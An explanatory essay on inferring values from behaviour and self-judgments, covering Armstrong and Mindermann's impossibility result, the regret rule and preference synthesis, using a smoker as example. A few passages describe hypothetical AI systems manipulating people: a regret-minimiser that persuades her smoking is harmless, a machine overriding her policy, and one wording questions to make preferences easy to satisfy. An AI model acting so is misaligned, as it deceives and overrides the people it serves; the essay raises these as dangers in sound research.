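# Using a person's own judgments of their mistakes to separate values from biases

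## Why choices alone do not show which were mistakes

People make choices that they themselves count as mistakes, and they have desires about their own desires, as when a person wants a drink and also wants not to want it. Both facts complicate value learning, the branch of AI alignment research that tries to give an AI system an accurate account of what a person wants. Much of this work uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program infers a person's goals from their actions. The inference goes wrong unless the program can distinguish actions that served the person's goals from actions that were errors. Some researchers have proposed using the person's own judgments of which actions were mistakes, whether she states them aloud or a machine reads them from her brain. The two main proposals are preference synthesis, by Stuart Armstrong, and MetaEthical.AI, by June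 Ku. Both depend on why a person's judgments of herself should have authority, whether anyone can find those judgments in a brain, and how reliable they are.

Suppose a smoker lights a cigarette after dinner, regrets it before she has finished it, and wishes she did not want cigarettes at all. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek et al., 2017) found that 71.5% of smokers in a nationally representative 2014 survey of American adults regretted having started. An observer who has only a record of this woman's actions sees her buy and smoke cigarettes year after year, and would naturally infer that she likes smoking.

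### Splitting behaviour into values and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised the observer's problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person's world as a set of states with a set of possible actions in each. Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every state. A reward function, R, gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1 and represents what she values. A planner, p, is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all her competence, biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A decomposition of her behaviour is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns that reward function into exactly what she does.

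The set-up assumes the observer knows the smoker's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, such as at a funeral, on a long flight, or after the price doubles. He can already predict her perfectly, so he would learn nothing more by watching her. His only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

The first theorem in the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The second part of the theorem is that if a planner can output π, some reward function makes it do so. The observer can therefore start from any values and find a planner that produces the behaviour, or start from any planner capable of the behaviour and find values that make it produce that behaviour.

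A simplified version of the smoker's problem covers one evening and two actions. Each row of this table is a way to separate the smoker's values from their biases, and each results in the smoker lighting a cigarette.

| Planner | Score for smoking | Score for abstaining | Planner's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest score |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest score |
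| Indifferent | Any | Any | Smoke, whatever the scores |

With the rational planner, she values smoking and gets what she wants. With the anti-rational planner, she values abstaining and reliably does the opposite. With the indifferent planner, her values could be anything, since they have no influence on what she does. Most people would choose a fourth reading, not in the table, in which she cares about her health and has a fairly competent planner that gives way to craving. This decomposition fits her behaviour exactly as well as the other three. All four give the same prediction for tomorrow evening, so nothing that happens then can decide between them.

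The two explanations imply different actions for a machine meant to help her. An assistant that maximises the rational smoker's reward function brings her cigarettes, and one that maximises the anti-rational planner's hides them. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to put a bound on how badly this can go. Regret, in the technical sense used here, is the value a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function, and the observer cannot exclude that function because her behaviour excludes none.

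Researchers had long known of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every score, or doubling every score, changes neither the best policy nor the person's order of preference, so this ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched a fully rational agent in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the ambiguity they describe remains however many environments the observer sees, because it comes from not knowing how rational the agent is. They treat it as an instance of Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

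In practice, researchers get around this problem by assuming a planner, usually noisy, or Boltzmann, rationality. Under this model, the person picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so she makes mistakes, but serious ones are rare. The assumption greatly affects what an observer can learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the person under observation is still learning how to act. If the observer assumes only that her average loss shrinks towards zero over time, he can in general learn only her preferred action in each state. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he can bound the error in his estimate of her reward function. The same paper acknowledges that people do not fit the Boltzmann model, which would require them to estimate the value of each action perfectly.

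Even if we assume a particular planner, a reward estimate can fit a person's choices without explaining them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, contains an estimate that always fits. It scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Suppose the smoker lights up on nine evenings out of ten. Smoking then scores log 0.9, about −0.11, and abstaining scores log 0.1, about −2.30. A noisily rational planner with these scores smokes on exactly nine evenings out of ten, but the scores only restate how often she smokes. They also combine the pleasure of the cigarette with any later harm she expects from it, the two things an observer would most want to separate. Experiments that change her environment could in principle separate them, but only given the assumption about her planner.

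Another approach is to treat errors as temporary. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of bias in people who interact with AI systems, notes that work on imperfect demonstrators tends to attribute their errors to temporary exploration that disappears with more data. The study instead asks whether behaviour can identify a person's bias at all. This question matters for cases like the smoker's, where the lapses have continued through twenty years of data.

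### Why the simplest decomposition does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest. This preference usually overcomes theorems like the one above. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that it does not help here.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Any decomposition of the smoker's behaviour already contains that behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. So no decomposition can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The next step runs in the other direction: start from the policy, and turn it into a decomposition with as little extra code as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann give three ways to do so, and call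 the results degenerate:

- the indifferent planner, which returns π for any input, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate score, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the lowest score, with the negative of that same reward function.

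These are the rows of the table, applied to her whole life instead of one evening. Each needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy, so its complexity is within a small constant of the minimum. An observer who follows Occam's razor may well conclude that the smoker wants to do exactly what she does, and so has never made a mistake. Under the anti-greedy planner, everything she has ever done is a mistake, and under the indifferent planner the word doesn't apply.

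The result holds only for what the paper calls reasonable programming languages, in which operations such as "take the highest score" have short programs. Someone could invent a language that gives the correct decomposition the code "0" and every other decomposition a very long code, but they would need to know the correct decomposition already.

Another pair that fits the same choices does not require a degenerate planner. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then proceeds as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two reversals cancel. Every decomposition therefore has a counterpart that gives the same policy with the opposite values and adds only two minus signs. If the sensible account of the smoker is that she values her health and sometimes lapses, the reversed account is that she values illness and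 her planner pursues the opposite of what she values, and an assistant that adopted this account would try to make her ill.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must include a large amount of detail about error. Their example is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to shift what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed their offers for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of people's biases would need to specify the size of such effects for each good and each person. For the smoker, it would need to specify how far each cigarette fell short of what she valued, if at all. A degenerate pair contains no such detail, because its verdict is the same for every act. The sensible decomposition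 also depends on judgments that vary. American and Indian subjects have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to certain gambles are rational.

Some readers have replied that Occam's razor may be sufficient. They accept that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but dispute that the sensible decomposition is more complex. It could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case every degenerate pair would have to contain it and would be slightly longer. They add that the argument against Occam's razor would also count against physics, where one could put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty.

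The reply is right that the paper leaves this step unproven. But even if the sensible decomposition were the shortest, it would be shorter than its mirror image by only about two minus signs, and a change of programming language could reverse that. Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent planner as simple as before, and the greedy pairs too if planners may read the code of a reward function. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair, whose planner is trivial, and limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but still allows hybrids that use one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in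 the rest. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as the reason why methods that use behaviour alone must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

Yet people regularly judge which of one another's choices were mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which ways of dividing behaviour into preferences and biases are right, and which cannot be deduced from observation. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short later essay, argues that such an assumption is needed because a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour does, so the rest has to come from somewhere else.

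Anchoring illustrates such an assumption. *Normative assumptions*, another essay on the same problem, compares three sales. In the first, the buyer hears a random number before making an offer. In the second, the seller insults or compliments the buyer. In the third, the seller does the same while the exchange is broadcast to the public. Suppose the buyer's offer shifts by the same amount each time. Almost everyone will call the first shift a bias, while the essay treats the third as perfectly rational and the second as somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same in all three sales, so the judgments differ because of a belief about which things matter to people, and that belief is the normative assumption.

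A designer could write such beliefs into a machine directly, for example by adding a rule that smoking is an error. The rule would suit the smoker but fail someone who smokes gladly, because it treats them alike. In the survey by Nayak and colleagues, more than a quarter of smokers did not report regret about having started.

The smoker herself does not treat them alike. Her regret over the cigarette is a self-judgment, a person's own verdict, spoken or unspoken, on one of her choices, desires or ways of deciding. Because she counts the cigarette as an error by her own standards, it is a self-judged mistake. Her wish not to want cigarettes is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how much weight they should get. It is an example of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called higher-order desires. Endorsement is approval of one's own desire or choice on reflection.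 She does not endorse her craving, but a smoker who smokes gladly may have the same craving and endorse it.

A person's own verdicts on her mistakes are an attractive basis for a normative assumption for two reasons. First, they bear directly on which of her actions were errors, which her choices leave open. Even a rule as simple as "stated regret is accurate" would rule out many decompositions of her behavior into values and biases. Second, the content of the verdicts comes from her. The designer decides only to rely on them, and two people who behave alike can still judge their actions differently. Ordinary life offers some psychological support for this approach. *Normative assumptions* observes that people come to see themselves as partly irrational when they regret their own decision and not merely its outcome, as in "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it!"

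But the theorem also applies to her verdicts, because a complete policy includes what she says. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) notes that one of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour and statements together is that she is always rational and that her statements are speech acts, made for their effect like a dishonest politician's promises. On that reading, the smoker enjoys smoking and also enjoys telling people that she regrets it. Ruling this out requires assuming that her verdicts are about her values, and that assumption has to come from outside her behaviour and statements.

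A person's thoughts can distinguish between motives that her choices leave ambiguous, since a policy records only what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and must decide whether to call. She may want money, or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. She might call because she wants money and estimates from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob and infers from his confident play that she will probably lose. Someone who could inspect the procedure in her head could tell which it was, but he would have to know that the part he took for an estimate of the cards really was one. For a human brain, that is a hard problem in its own right.

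A comment by Sammy Martin on Armstrong's essay suggests a way to use people's verdicts on their own choices without trusting them completely. It treats what people do and what they approve of as separate evidence about the same preferences, each with different biases. For example, people discount the future more heavily in what they do than in what they approve of, so a gap between the smoker's habit and her opinion of it would suggest that one of them is biased. The method does not help where the same bias distorts both, and someone still has to decide whether the habit or the opinion is the error.

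Armstrong and Mindermann warn against "simply" using a person's assessment of her own rationality. They cite work in which merely changing the order of the questions changed people's reports of their own values, and an experiment on gambles in which some participants reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People also have blind spots about their own biases. Checking one statement against another raises the same problem again, as *Normative assumptions* points out, because a person who can mislead about her values can also mislead about whether she was telling the truth. If the smoker calls her cigarette a mistake on Monday and defends it on Friday, the observer needs a further assumption to choose between the two judgments.

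## Taking stated regret as the mark of a mistake

The simplest way to use a person's judgments of her mistakes is to believe her whenever she says she regrets something. Armstrong's first proposal, in *Normative assumptions*, is a rule of this kind. He makes the normative assumption that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward function, and tries the rule on an example small enough to write out in full.

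### A sword, a phone and four weights

Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. Afterwards she says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. These two responses are her whole policy, because chance picks the gift. Her reward function has four weights, any of which can be negative:

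- α is how much more she values the sword than the phone;
- β is how much she values saying "happy" over "unhappy", whatever the gift;
- γ is the extra value of saying "happy" when she has the sword;
- δ is the extra value of saying "happy" when she has the phone.

The last three weights treat her words as pure speech acts, which she may like or dislike performing whatever she thinks of the gift.

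Armstrong considers two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational. A rational person holding the sword says "happy" only if β + γ is at least zero. When she is holding the phone, she says "unhappy" only if β + δ is at most zero, so γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. The anti-rational planner reverses both conditions, which gives γ ≤ −β ≤ δ. One reader could not derive these inequalities from the essay's formula, which multiplies each weight by a reward term of unstated size. Armstrong replied in the comments that he meant each term to equal 0 or 1, so only the weights matter.

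Neither condition involves α. Nothing she does affects which gift arrives, so her behaviour is compatible with any preference between them. The regret rule does constrain α. She said she was unhappy with the phone and happy with the sword, so α ≥ 0. This still allows α = 0, which would mean she does not care which gift she gets. The table gives one set of weights for each kind of reading, with β = 0 in all of them.

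| Planner | α | γ | δ | What she wants | Fits the regret rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 1 | −1 | The sword, and to say so | Yes |
| Rational | −1 | 1 | −1 | The phone, and to pretend otherwise | No |
| Anti-rational | 1 | −1 | 1 | The sword, and to pretend otherwise | Yes |
| Anti-rational | −1 | −1 | 1 | The phone, and to say so | No |

The rule determines which gift she prefers but not whether she is rational. It is still consistent with an anti-rational person who wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but fails so completely at lying that she tells the truth.

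Armstrong's remedy is to let her influence which gift she gets. Suppose she tries to get the sword and then says she wanted it. A rational person who wanted the sword would do both, but an anti-rational person who wanted it would have tried to avoid getting it. A planner could still be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them, but it would be more complex than one that is rational about both. Occam's razor therefore starts to favor the planner that is rational about both, especially over many variants of the experiment.

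The example succeeds partly because its list of planners is short and omits the indifferent planner. That planner, paired with a reward function that favours the sword, fits everything she says and does, and the pair is about as simple as any other account.

### What the rule settles about the smoker

After the cigarette the smoker says, "I wish I hadn't." If that is accurate, abstaining scores higher than smoking.

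The rational decomposition in the earlier table contradicts this, so the rule eliminates it. The rule keeps the anti-rational decomposition, and it keeps the indifferent planner only with reward functions that rank abstaining above smoking. It also keeps the sensible reading, in which she values her health but gives way to craving.

An assistant could ignore the differences between the remaining accounts for this one cigarette, since all of them imply that she would have done better without it. The differences matter for the choices she never comments on. Suppose she phones her sister later that evening and doesn't comment on the call. If her planner is anti-rational, she dislikes talking to her sister, and an assistant that adopted this account would try to prevent the next call. If her planner is fairly competent, she enjoys talking to her sister. If her planner is indifferent, the call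 is no evidence of whether she enjoys it.

Treating silence as approval would be a second normative assumption, and a doubtful one, because people pass over most of their choices without comment, including some they would condemn if asked. The observer would do better to ask. If she says she is glad she called, and he believes expressions of satisfaction as well as regret, he can rule out a planner that is anti-rational about everything, because it would have kept her from calling. He still cannot rule out the indifferent planner. It ignores the reward function, so no verdict about her values can conflict with it.

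The rule can also give contradictory results. One reader of Armstrong's essay imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which a person regrets every choice she makes. If the smoker regretted smoking whenever she smoked and regretted abstaining whenever she abstained, the rule would rank each option above the other, so her regret would not show which she preferred.

### Why the rule has to be an assumption

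Saying she regrets smoking is also behaviour, so a rational planner that values smoking and then saying she regrets it still fits everything the smoker does and says. The gift example has the same structure, with a person who wants the phone and also wants to pretend otherwise.

More evidence of the same kind does not help. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the smoker values abstaining and lapses, or that she values smoking and then voicing regret. Both accounts predict with certainty that she will voice regret tonight, so hearing it leaves the odds at one to one, however many evenings he listens. *Normative assumptions* describes the regret rule as an extra update on top of the ordinary one. When she voices regret, the observer shifts the odds by some factor, perhaps nine to one, towards the account whose values match her words, though nothing she does can show that this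 factor is right. He could get the same result by giving the mismatched account a lower probability from the start, and Armstrong notes that the choice between these methods depends on which is easier to compute.

Armstrong concludes that a normative assumption is part of the definition of a person's reward function. On this view, the regret rule helps define a person's values rather than measuring values that already exist, and the only test of the rule is whether people judge the resulting definition to be good. A commenter objected that this assumes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think or feel. A realist could accept the same rule and treat regret as fallible evidence of something real. A realist and an anti-realist would build similar machines, but the realist would have to allow that the rule might be wrong even if everyone were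 content with its results.

Armstrong is lukewarm about the rule, mainly because the meaning of regret depends on context. A person who has just opened a present from a beloved but formal relative may say she is happy with it whatever she feels, and her complaint about one gift may really be about another. The designer could list the contexts in which regret is reliable, but a long list of exceptions would remove the simplicity that made the rule attractive. Without such a list, the observer must again separate values from complicated noise and bias. Armstrong thinks the weaker assumption that stated regret is often correct still helps somewhat when combined with a preference for simple accounts.

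He also warns that a designer who relied on this assumption alone might create a regret-minimiser. The smoker's assistant could reduce her regret by helping her to stop smoking, but it could also persuade her that smoking is harmless or discourage her from thinking about it. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a related danger, in which a machine can either leave a person alone or replace her policy with one that maximises a reward function of the machine's choosing. If the substitute values are easy to satisfy, replacing her policy may have the higher expected score, even when the machine assigns a low probability to those values being hers. Their formalism can describe the result as an override, in which her values stay the same but her behaviour stops serving them. The regret rule alone cannot identify the override, because it would accept whatever she said after the manipulation.

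### From regret to answers, emotions and stories

An observer who can believe a person's regrets might also believe her other statements about her values. Armstrong considers this extension but runs into the earlier problem that the person can mislead the observer about her honesty as well as her values. Having other people label her lies and half-truths does not solve this, because their biases would then determine which of her statements the observer believes.

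*Using lying to detect human values* proposes a partial way around this problem. A designer can check whether a statement about the world is a lie, so they could train a program to recognise lies about facts and then run it on statements about values. This requires another normative assumption, that lying about values resembles lying about facts. Armstrong accepts it because he thinks people have a model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts to them. He expects people to show the same grimaces and hesitations when they lie about either.

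Such a program might catch a smoker who expresses regret only to please her doctor. It would miss someone who is sincerely wrong about herself, as a commenter on the proposal pointed out. Many people sincerely claim to love animals but overlook their own contrary behaviour, which is obvious to everyone else. Another commenter noted that "I value animals" is much less informative than "I value animals more than economic growth". Similarly, if a smoker says "I regret that cigarette", we learn that she ranks abstaining above smoking, but not by how much or what she would give up to abstain.

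Armstrong then asks what people rely on when they call a choice irrational. They rely partly on logical rules, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But nobody objects to a person who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. Before applying such rules, people must judge which differences between situations are irrelevant, as they judge the random number in anchoring to be.

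One reader took the argument further, using the money pump, a series of trades in which a person with circular preferences pays at every step and ends up where she started. A person who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment, though philosophers and economists often present the money pump as proof of irrationality. The reader concluded that an account of bias needs psychology, because what counts as a bias depends on what people care about.

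Armstrong looks for that account in emotions and in the shared stories that people tell about themselves and others. In these stories a person has a few large, complex concerns, such as shame or joy, and people dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions that they could lose without changing who they are. The smoker may tell a story in which her craving is a compulsion and her health is a real concern. If another smoker sees cigarettes as part of the life he chose, the same method would count his smoking as a value.

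To put this into practice, Armstrong suggests that designers first choose the emotions and narratives they consider important and train a program to recognise them, even imperfectly. The program would then learn from people's answers and ask its own questions. He concedes that the initial labels are human answers too, but he would start with them because he suspects that a program that begins with categories people find meaningful is less likely to reach pathological conclusions than one that invents its own. He gives no experiment to support this, and he accepts that different people and cultures would choose different categories.

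*Resolving human values completely and adequately* considers a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. He sometimes eats bacon or wants to, feels sad about gaining weight and ashamed of his lack of discipline, and sometimes takes steps in advance to keep himself from eating it. Armstrong argues that, with suitable normative assumptions, a machine could infer from these signs that he values both bacon and slimness. The regret rule alone would only rank one option above the other. Considering signs beyond regret would likewise allow that the smoker takes real pleasure in the cigarette and also counts smoking it as a mistake.

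### Short rules and complicated values

Armstrong argues that even with all these additions, the normative assumptions need not be as complicated as the values they are meant to identify, because a short rule can point to a complicated object. For example, suppose an agent is a computer program whose code the designer can read. A scanner looks for a component that takes a history of events and returns a number, and another that takes the first component and a history and returns an action. If the scanner can confirm that the program always chooses its actions by running the second component on the first, it reports the first as the reward function. Otherwise it reports a reward of zero everywhere.

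The scanner can be short even if the reward function it finds is very long. It will not work on every program, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking what programs do, but it will work on many programs whose code has a clear enough structure. Armstrong acknowledges that it would return zero for a human brain. He hopes for a more complicated scanner that would work on people. That scanner could contain many assumptions about how people think, since its results for other agents would not matter.

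This argument has a limit, because the output of a rule cannot have much more information, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, than the rule and its input combined. The scanner can find a complicated reward function because the agent's code already contains one. In the smoker's case, the rule "stated regret is accurate" is also very short, and its input, a lifetime of her regrets, could be very long. But those regrets are part of her policy. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that a sensible account of a person contains a great deal of information beyond her policy, then a short rule applied only to what she does and says cannot recover it. The rest would have to come from another source, such as the structure of her brain, or from a longer list of assumptions.

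### Regretting a decision and regretting an outcome

In the gift example, the person decides nothing that affects the gift, so her regret shows only that she would have preferred the other outcome. The smoker's regret is also meant to show that she chose badly by her own standards. A rule that treats all regret as the mark of a mistake doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of regret.

Suppose the smoker tries a nicotine patch. She knows that it helps nine users in ten and gives the tenth a painful rash. She scores being helped at 1, the rash at −1, and going without the patch at 0. The expected score of using the patch is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it is the better choice. She gets the rash and says, "I wish I'd never put that thing on." An observer who treats this regret as a sign of a mistake will conclude that she was wrong to try the patch, and an assistant that acts on his conclusion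 will steer her away from a good way of quitting.

The observer can also make the opposite error. Suppose she breaks a resolution not to smoke, goes outside for a cigarette, and meets an old friend she had lost touch with. She is glad she went out. The observer may record that she approves of smoking, when she approves only of having met her friend.

Armstrong's later account of regret suits outcomes better than decisions. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part I* he argues that normative assumptions are ways of reaching the models that people use to judge themselves and others. These models are often fragments, such as "I'm irrational around them". Regret is useful because it reveals a gap between what someone's model predicted and what happened. He compares it to temporal difference learning, in which a program corrects its predictions using the difference between the reward it expected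 and the reward it received. The rash fits this description. The smoker's cigarette may not, because after twenty years she knows how she will feel once she has finished it. Craving may make her overestimate the pleasure each time, which would still leave a gap. But if she already thought lighting it was a mistake, her regret does not come from surprise.

The most useful question for separating these cases is whether she would make the same choice again, knowing only what she knew then. She would probably say yes about the patch and no about the cigarette after dinner. She might also say yes about her first cigarette, at fifteen, if she believed at the time she could stop whenever she liked. So the observer also needs to ask whether she was right about the odds.

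| Event | Her reaction | Same choice again, knowing only what she knew? | Right about the odds? | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch gives her a rash | Regret | Yes | Yes | Bad luck |
| Her first cigarette | Regret | Yes | No | A false belief |
| The cigarette after dinner | Regret | No | Yes | The decision |
| The cigarette that led to her friend | Gladness | No | Yes | The decision, despite a good result |

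Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the limitations that a planner has to represent, so only the rash doesn't reflect a fault in her planner. The sources of regret also call for different kinds of help. After the rash, an assistant might find her another kind of patch. At fifteen, she needed accurate information about addiction. Information would help little with the cigarette after dinner, because she already has it.

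The observer can check the answers by asking two more questions. One is whether she would still call the choice a mistake if it had turned out well, which separates the cigarette from the meeting with her friend. The other is whether she thought it was a mistake at the time. Her replies depend on memory, and knowing how things turned out can distort them. They are also further behaviour for the observer to interpret, so he has to assume that they are accurate, as he did with her regret. *Normative assumptions* accepts the need for such assumptions. Armstrong suggests asking people whether regret in a particular situation is likely to be genuine, and taking their answers as correct, to build a more detailed account of when regret is reliable. He also mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body.

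The same questions can show that a regret does not mark a mistake. A smoker might hate his morning cough, know that smoking causes it, and say he would smoke the same cigarettes again. The regret rule would count his smoking as an error, but by his own account he has decided to accept the cough in order to smoke.

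## How Armstrong uses meta-preferences to reweight preferences

The smoker who accepts his morning cough has two conflicting preferences, and he knows how he weighs them against each other. The regret rule cannot represent this weighing, because it treats each regret as a judgment of one choice. In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposes a procedure he calls synthesis, which collects a person's many small preferences, weights them, adjusts the weights according to her preferences about her own preferences, and adds up the result. The output is a single utility function, which scores states of the world and of the person herself and plays the role that the reward function had in his earlier work. An observer with this function could call a choice a mistake whenever another available option scored higher, whether or not the person ever said she regretted the choice.

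### Preferences inside mental models

Behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person values, so Armstrong looks for values in the mental models people use to think about situations. These models include only a few things. A woman deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema thinks about the film, the friend and herself, and leaves out almost everything else. If she thinks the evening would be better with the friend, she has a partial preference, which compares situations in a single respect and holds the rest constant. Armstrong's other examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging.

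Armstrong counts any judgment of this kind as a preference, including the judgment that an action was a mistake or a behaviour foolish. His synthesis therefore treats the smoker's "I shouldn't have lit that" as a preference, just like her "I'd love one now". Under the regret rule, her regret determined which option she preferred. In Armstrong's synthesis, it is one preference among many, and its influence depends on how strongly she feels it.

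Armstrong acknowledges that placing preferences in mental models is a normative assumption. It avoids the theorem he proved with Mindermann, which concerns only what a person does. It also commits him against some versions of functionalism, a family of views that define a mental state by what it does, because he gives weight to inner differences that never show in behaviour. He defends the choice in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview about the agenda, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He argues that people's actions and statements can both misrepresent what they want, but that a person who is knowingly lying can tell because her words differ from what she is modelling.

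To use such a model, an observer has to know what its parts refer to. Armstrong would test claims about this by checking whether they help predict what the person does. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain pattern of brain activity stands for hunger, but the pattern appears only when the person is having sex. The claim doesn't help predict when the person will eat, so it is wrong, and the pattern probably stands for sex instead. The test needs safeguards, because someone who is free to define very complicated internal variables can always find one that happens to match. Armstrong also thinks researchers can learn about the models without a brain scanner, because what a person says she wants is good evidence of what she is modelling when she has no reason to lie.

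### Asking without steering

At any one moment a person has perhaps one such model in mind, and it is often unrelated to what the observer cares about. Asking her about that subject can create the preference the question was supposed to reveal. *Resolving human values completely and adequately* gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. If the description she hears begins "lazy people can cheat by...", she will be against it, and if it begins "efficient people can optimise by...", she will be in favour. An AI system that later had to satisfy her preferences could choose the wording that made them easiest to satisfy.

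Armstrong defines the smoker's preferences by her responses to one-step hypotheticals, which are questions that take her a single step away from her present experience, without a long description that could sway her. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, but a lengthy account of life in space is not. The observer might ask the smoker whether she would want a cigarette after dinner tomorrow, and whether she would still want it if it did her no harm. Her preferences include the answers she would give even to questions nobody asks her, and the AI system estimates those answers.

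Armstrong adds several precautions. If a question sets off a long chain of reasoning, the answer mixes several preferences, and the observer has to separate them. He accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could meet its condition. Otherwise, a preference such as "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it" would let a persuasive talker get around the ban on long descriptions. He also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as a world in which plants are conscious. Even if the person feels completely certain about such a world, the observer doubts that her concepts still work there.

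These rules limit how far a questioner can push her, but they don't determine which wording to use when two short ones push her in opposite directions, as the two descriptions of liposuction do. In the earlier essay, Armstrong handled such cases by averaging over the futures in which she would form a view "naturally", without undue influence from the AI system. He said that defining those futures was vitally important and that he had not yet done so.

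### From fragments to a sum

A preference about one cinema trip doesn't cover most of the choices an assistant would face. Armstrong therefore groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover all possible situations. A woman's fear of that alley might become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft. This aversion applies to every situation but concerns only those harms, so it doesn't cover whether she likes the cinema. He expects machine learning to do the grouping and extending.

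The procedure next puts the preferences on a common scale, because the size of a score means nothing on its own. In the interview, Armstrong says he currently scores the best possible outcome for each preference as one and the average outcome as zero. He has not found a method with all the formal properties he would like, though he considers several acceptable. The procedure then weights each preference by how strongly the person feels it and adds the weighted scores.

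Armstrong argues that adding preferences together works better than one might expect, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could satisfy both preferences by doing charity work and playing aggressive online games. He makes an exception for preferences about the kind of person one wants to be, such as wanting to believe only the truth. These seem more fragile, and maximizing a sum could mean sacrificing one of them completely for a large gain elsewhere. For these he suggests a smooth minimum, a function whose value stays close to its lowest input, so that no part of a person's identity suffers too much.

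People do not have utility functions, and Armstrong does not claim they do, but he wants to represent a person's preferences as one because other kinds of preference tend to drift. Someone with circular preferences, as in the money pump, may notice the circle and stop trading, and what she ends up with then depends on where she started and which offers came first. One commenter on the agenda doubted that a utility function was the right form for a person's values but accepted that some formal process of synthesis was necessary. Armstrong holds that a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preference, including a wish to let the order of events decide the outcome.

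### Letting her judge her own preferences

By default, the sum does not favour one kind of preference over another, so a wish to be thin does not outweigh a wish for the piece of cake on the table. But many people think their long-term wishes should count for more than their passing ones, and Armstrong lets that opinion change the result. His procedure first combines a person's meta-preferences in the same way as any other preferences, then uses the combined meta-preference to raise or lower the weights of the preferences it is about.

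Suppose the smoker's wish for an evening cigarette has weight 3 and her wish to protect her health has weight 2 (these numbers are invented, not Armstrong's). For simplicity, suppose also that smoking satisfies only the first wish and abstaining only the second, so smoking scores 3 and abstaining scores 2. Her meta-preference, a wish not to want cigarettes, lowers the weight of her wish for the evening cigarette.

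| Effect of her meta-preference | Score for smoking | Score for abstaining | Better by her synthesised values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | Smoking |
| Multiplies the weight of smoking by 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Abstaining |
| Multiplies the weight of smoking by 0.8 | 2.4 | 2 | Smoking |

The cigarette after dinner was a mistake only if the meta-preference removes more than a third of the weight on her desire for it. Halving the weight is enough, but if the meta-preference multiplies it by 0.8, the cigarette was still the right choice by her own values, even though she wishes she did not want it. This agrees with Armstrong's view that a meta-preference does not override other preferences just because it is about them. He says a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

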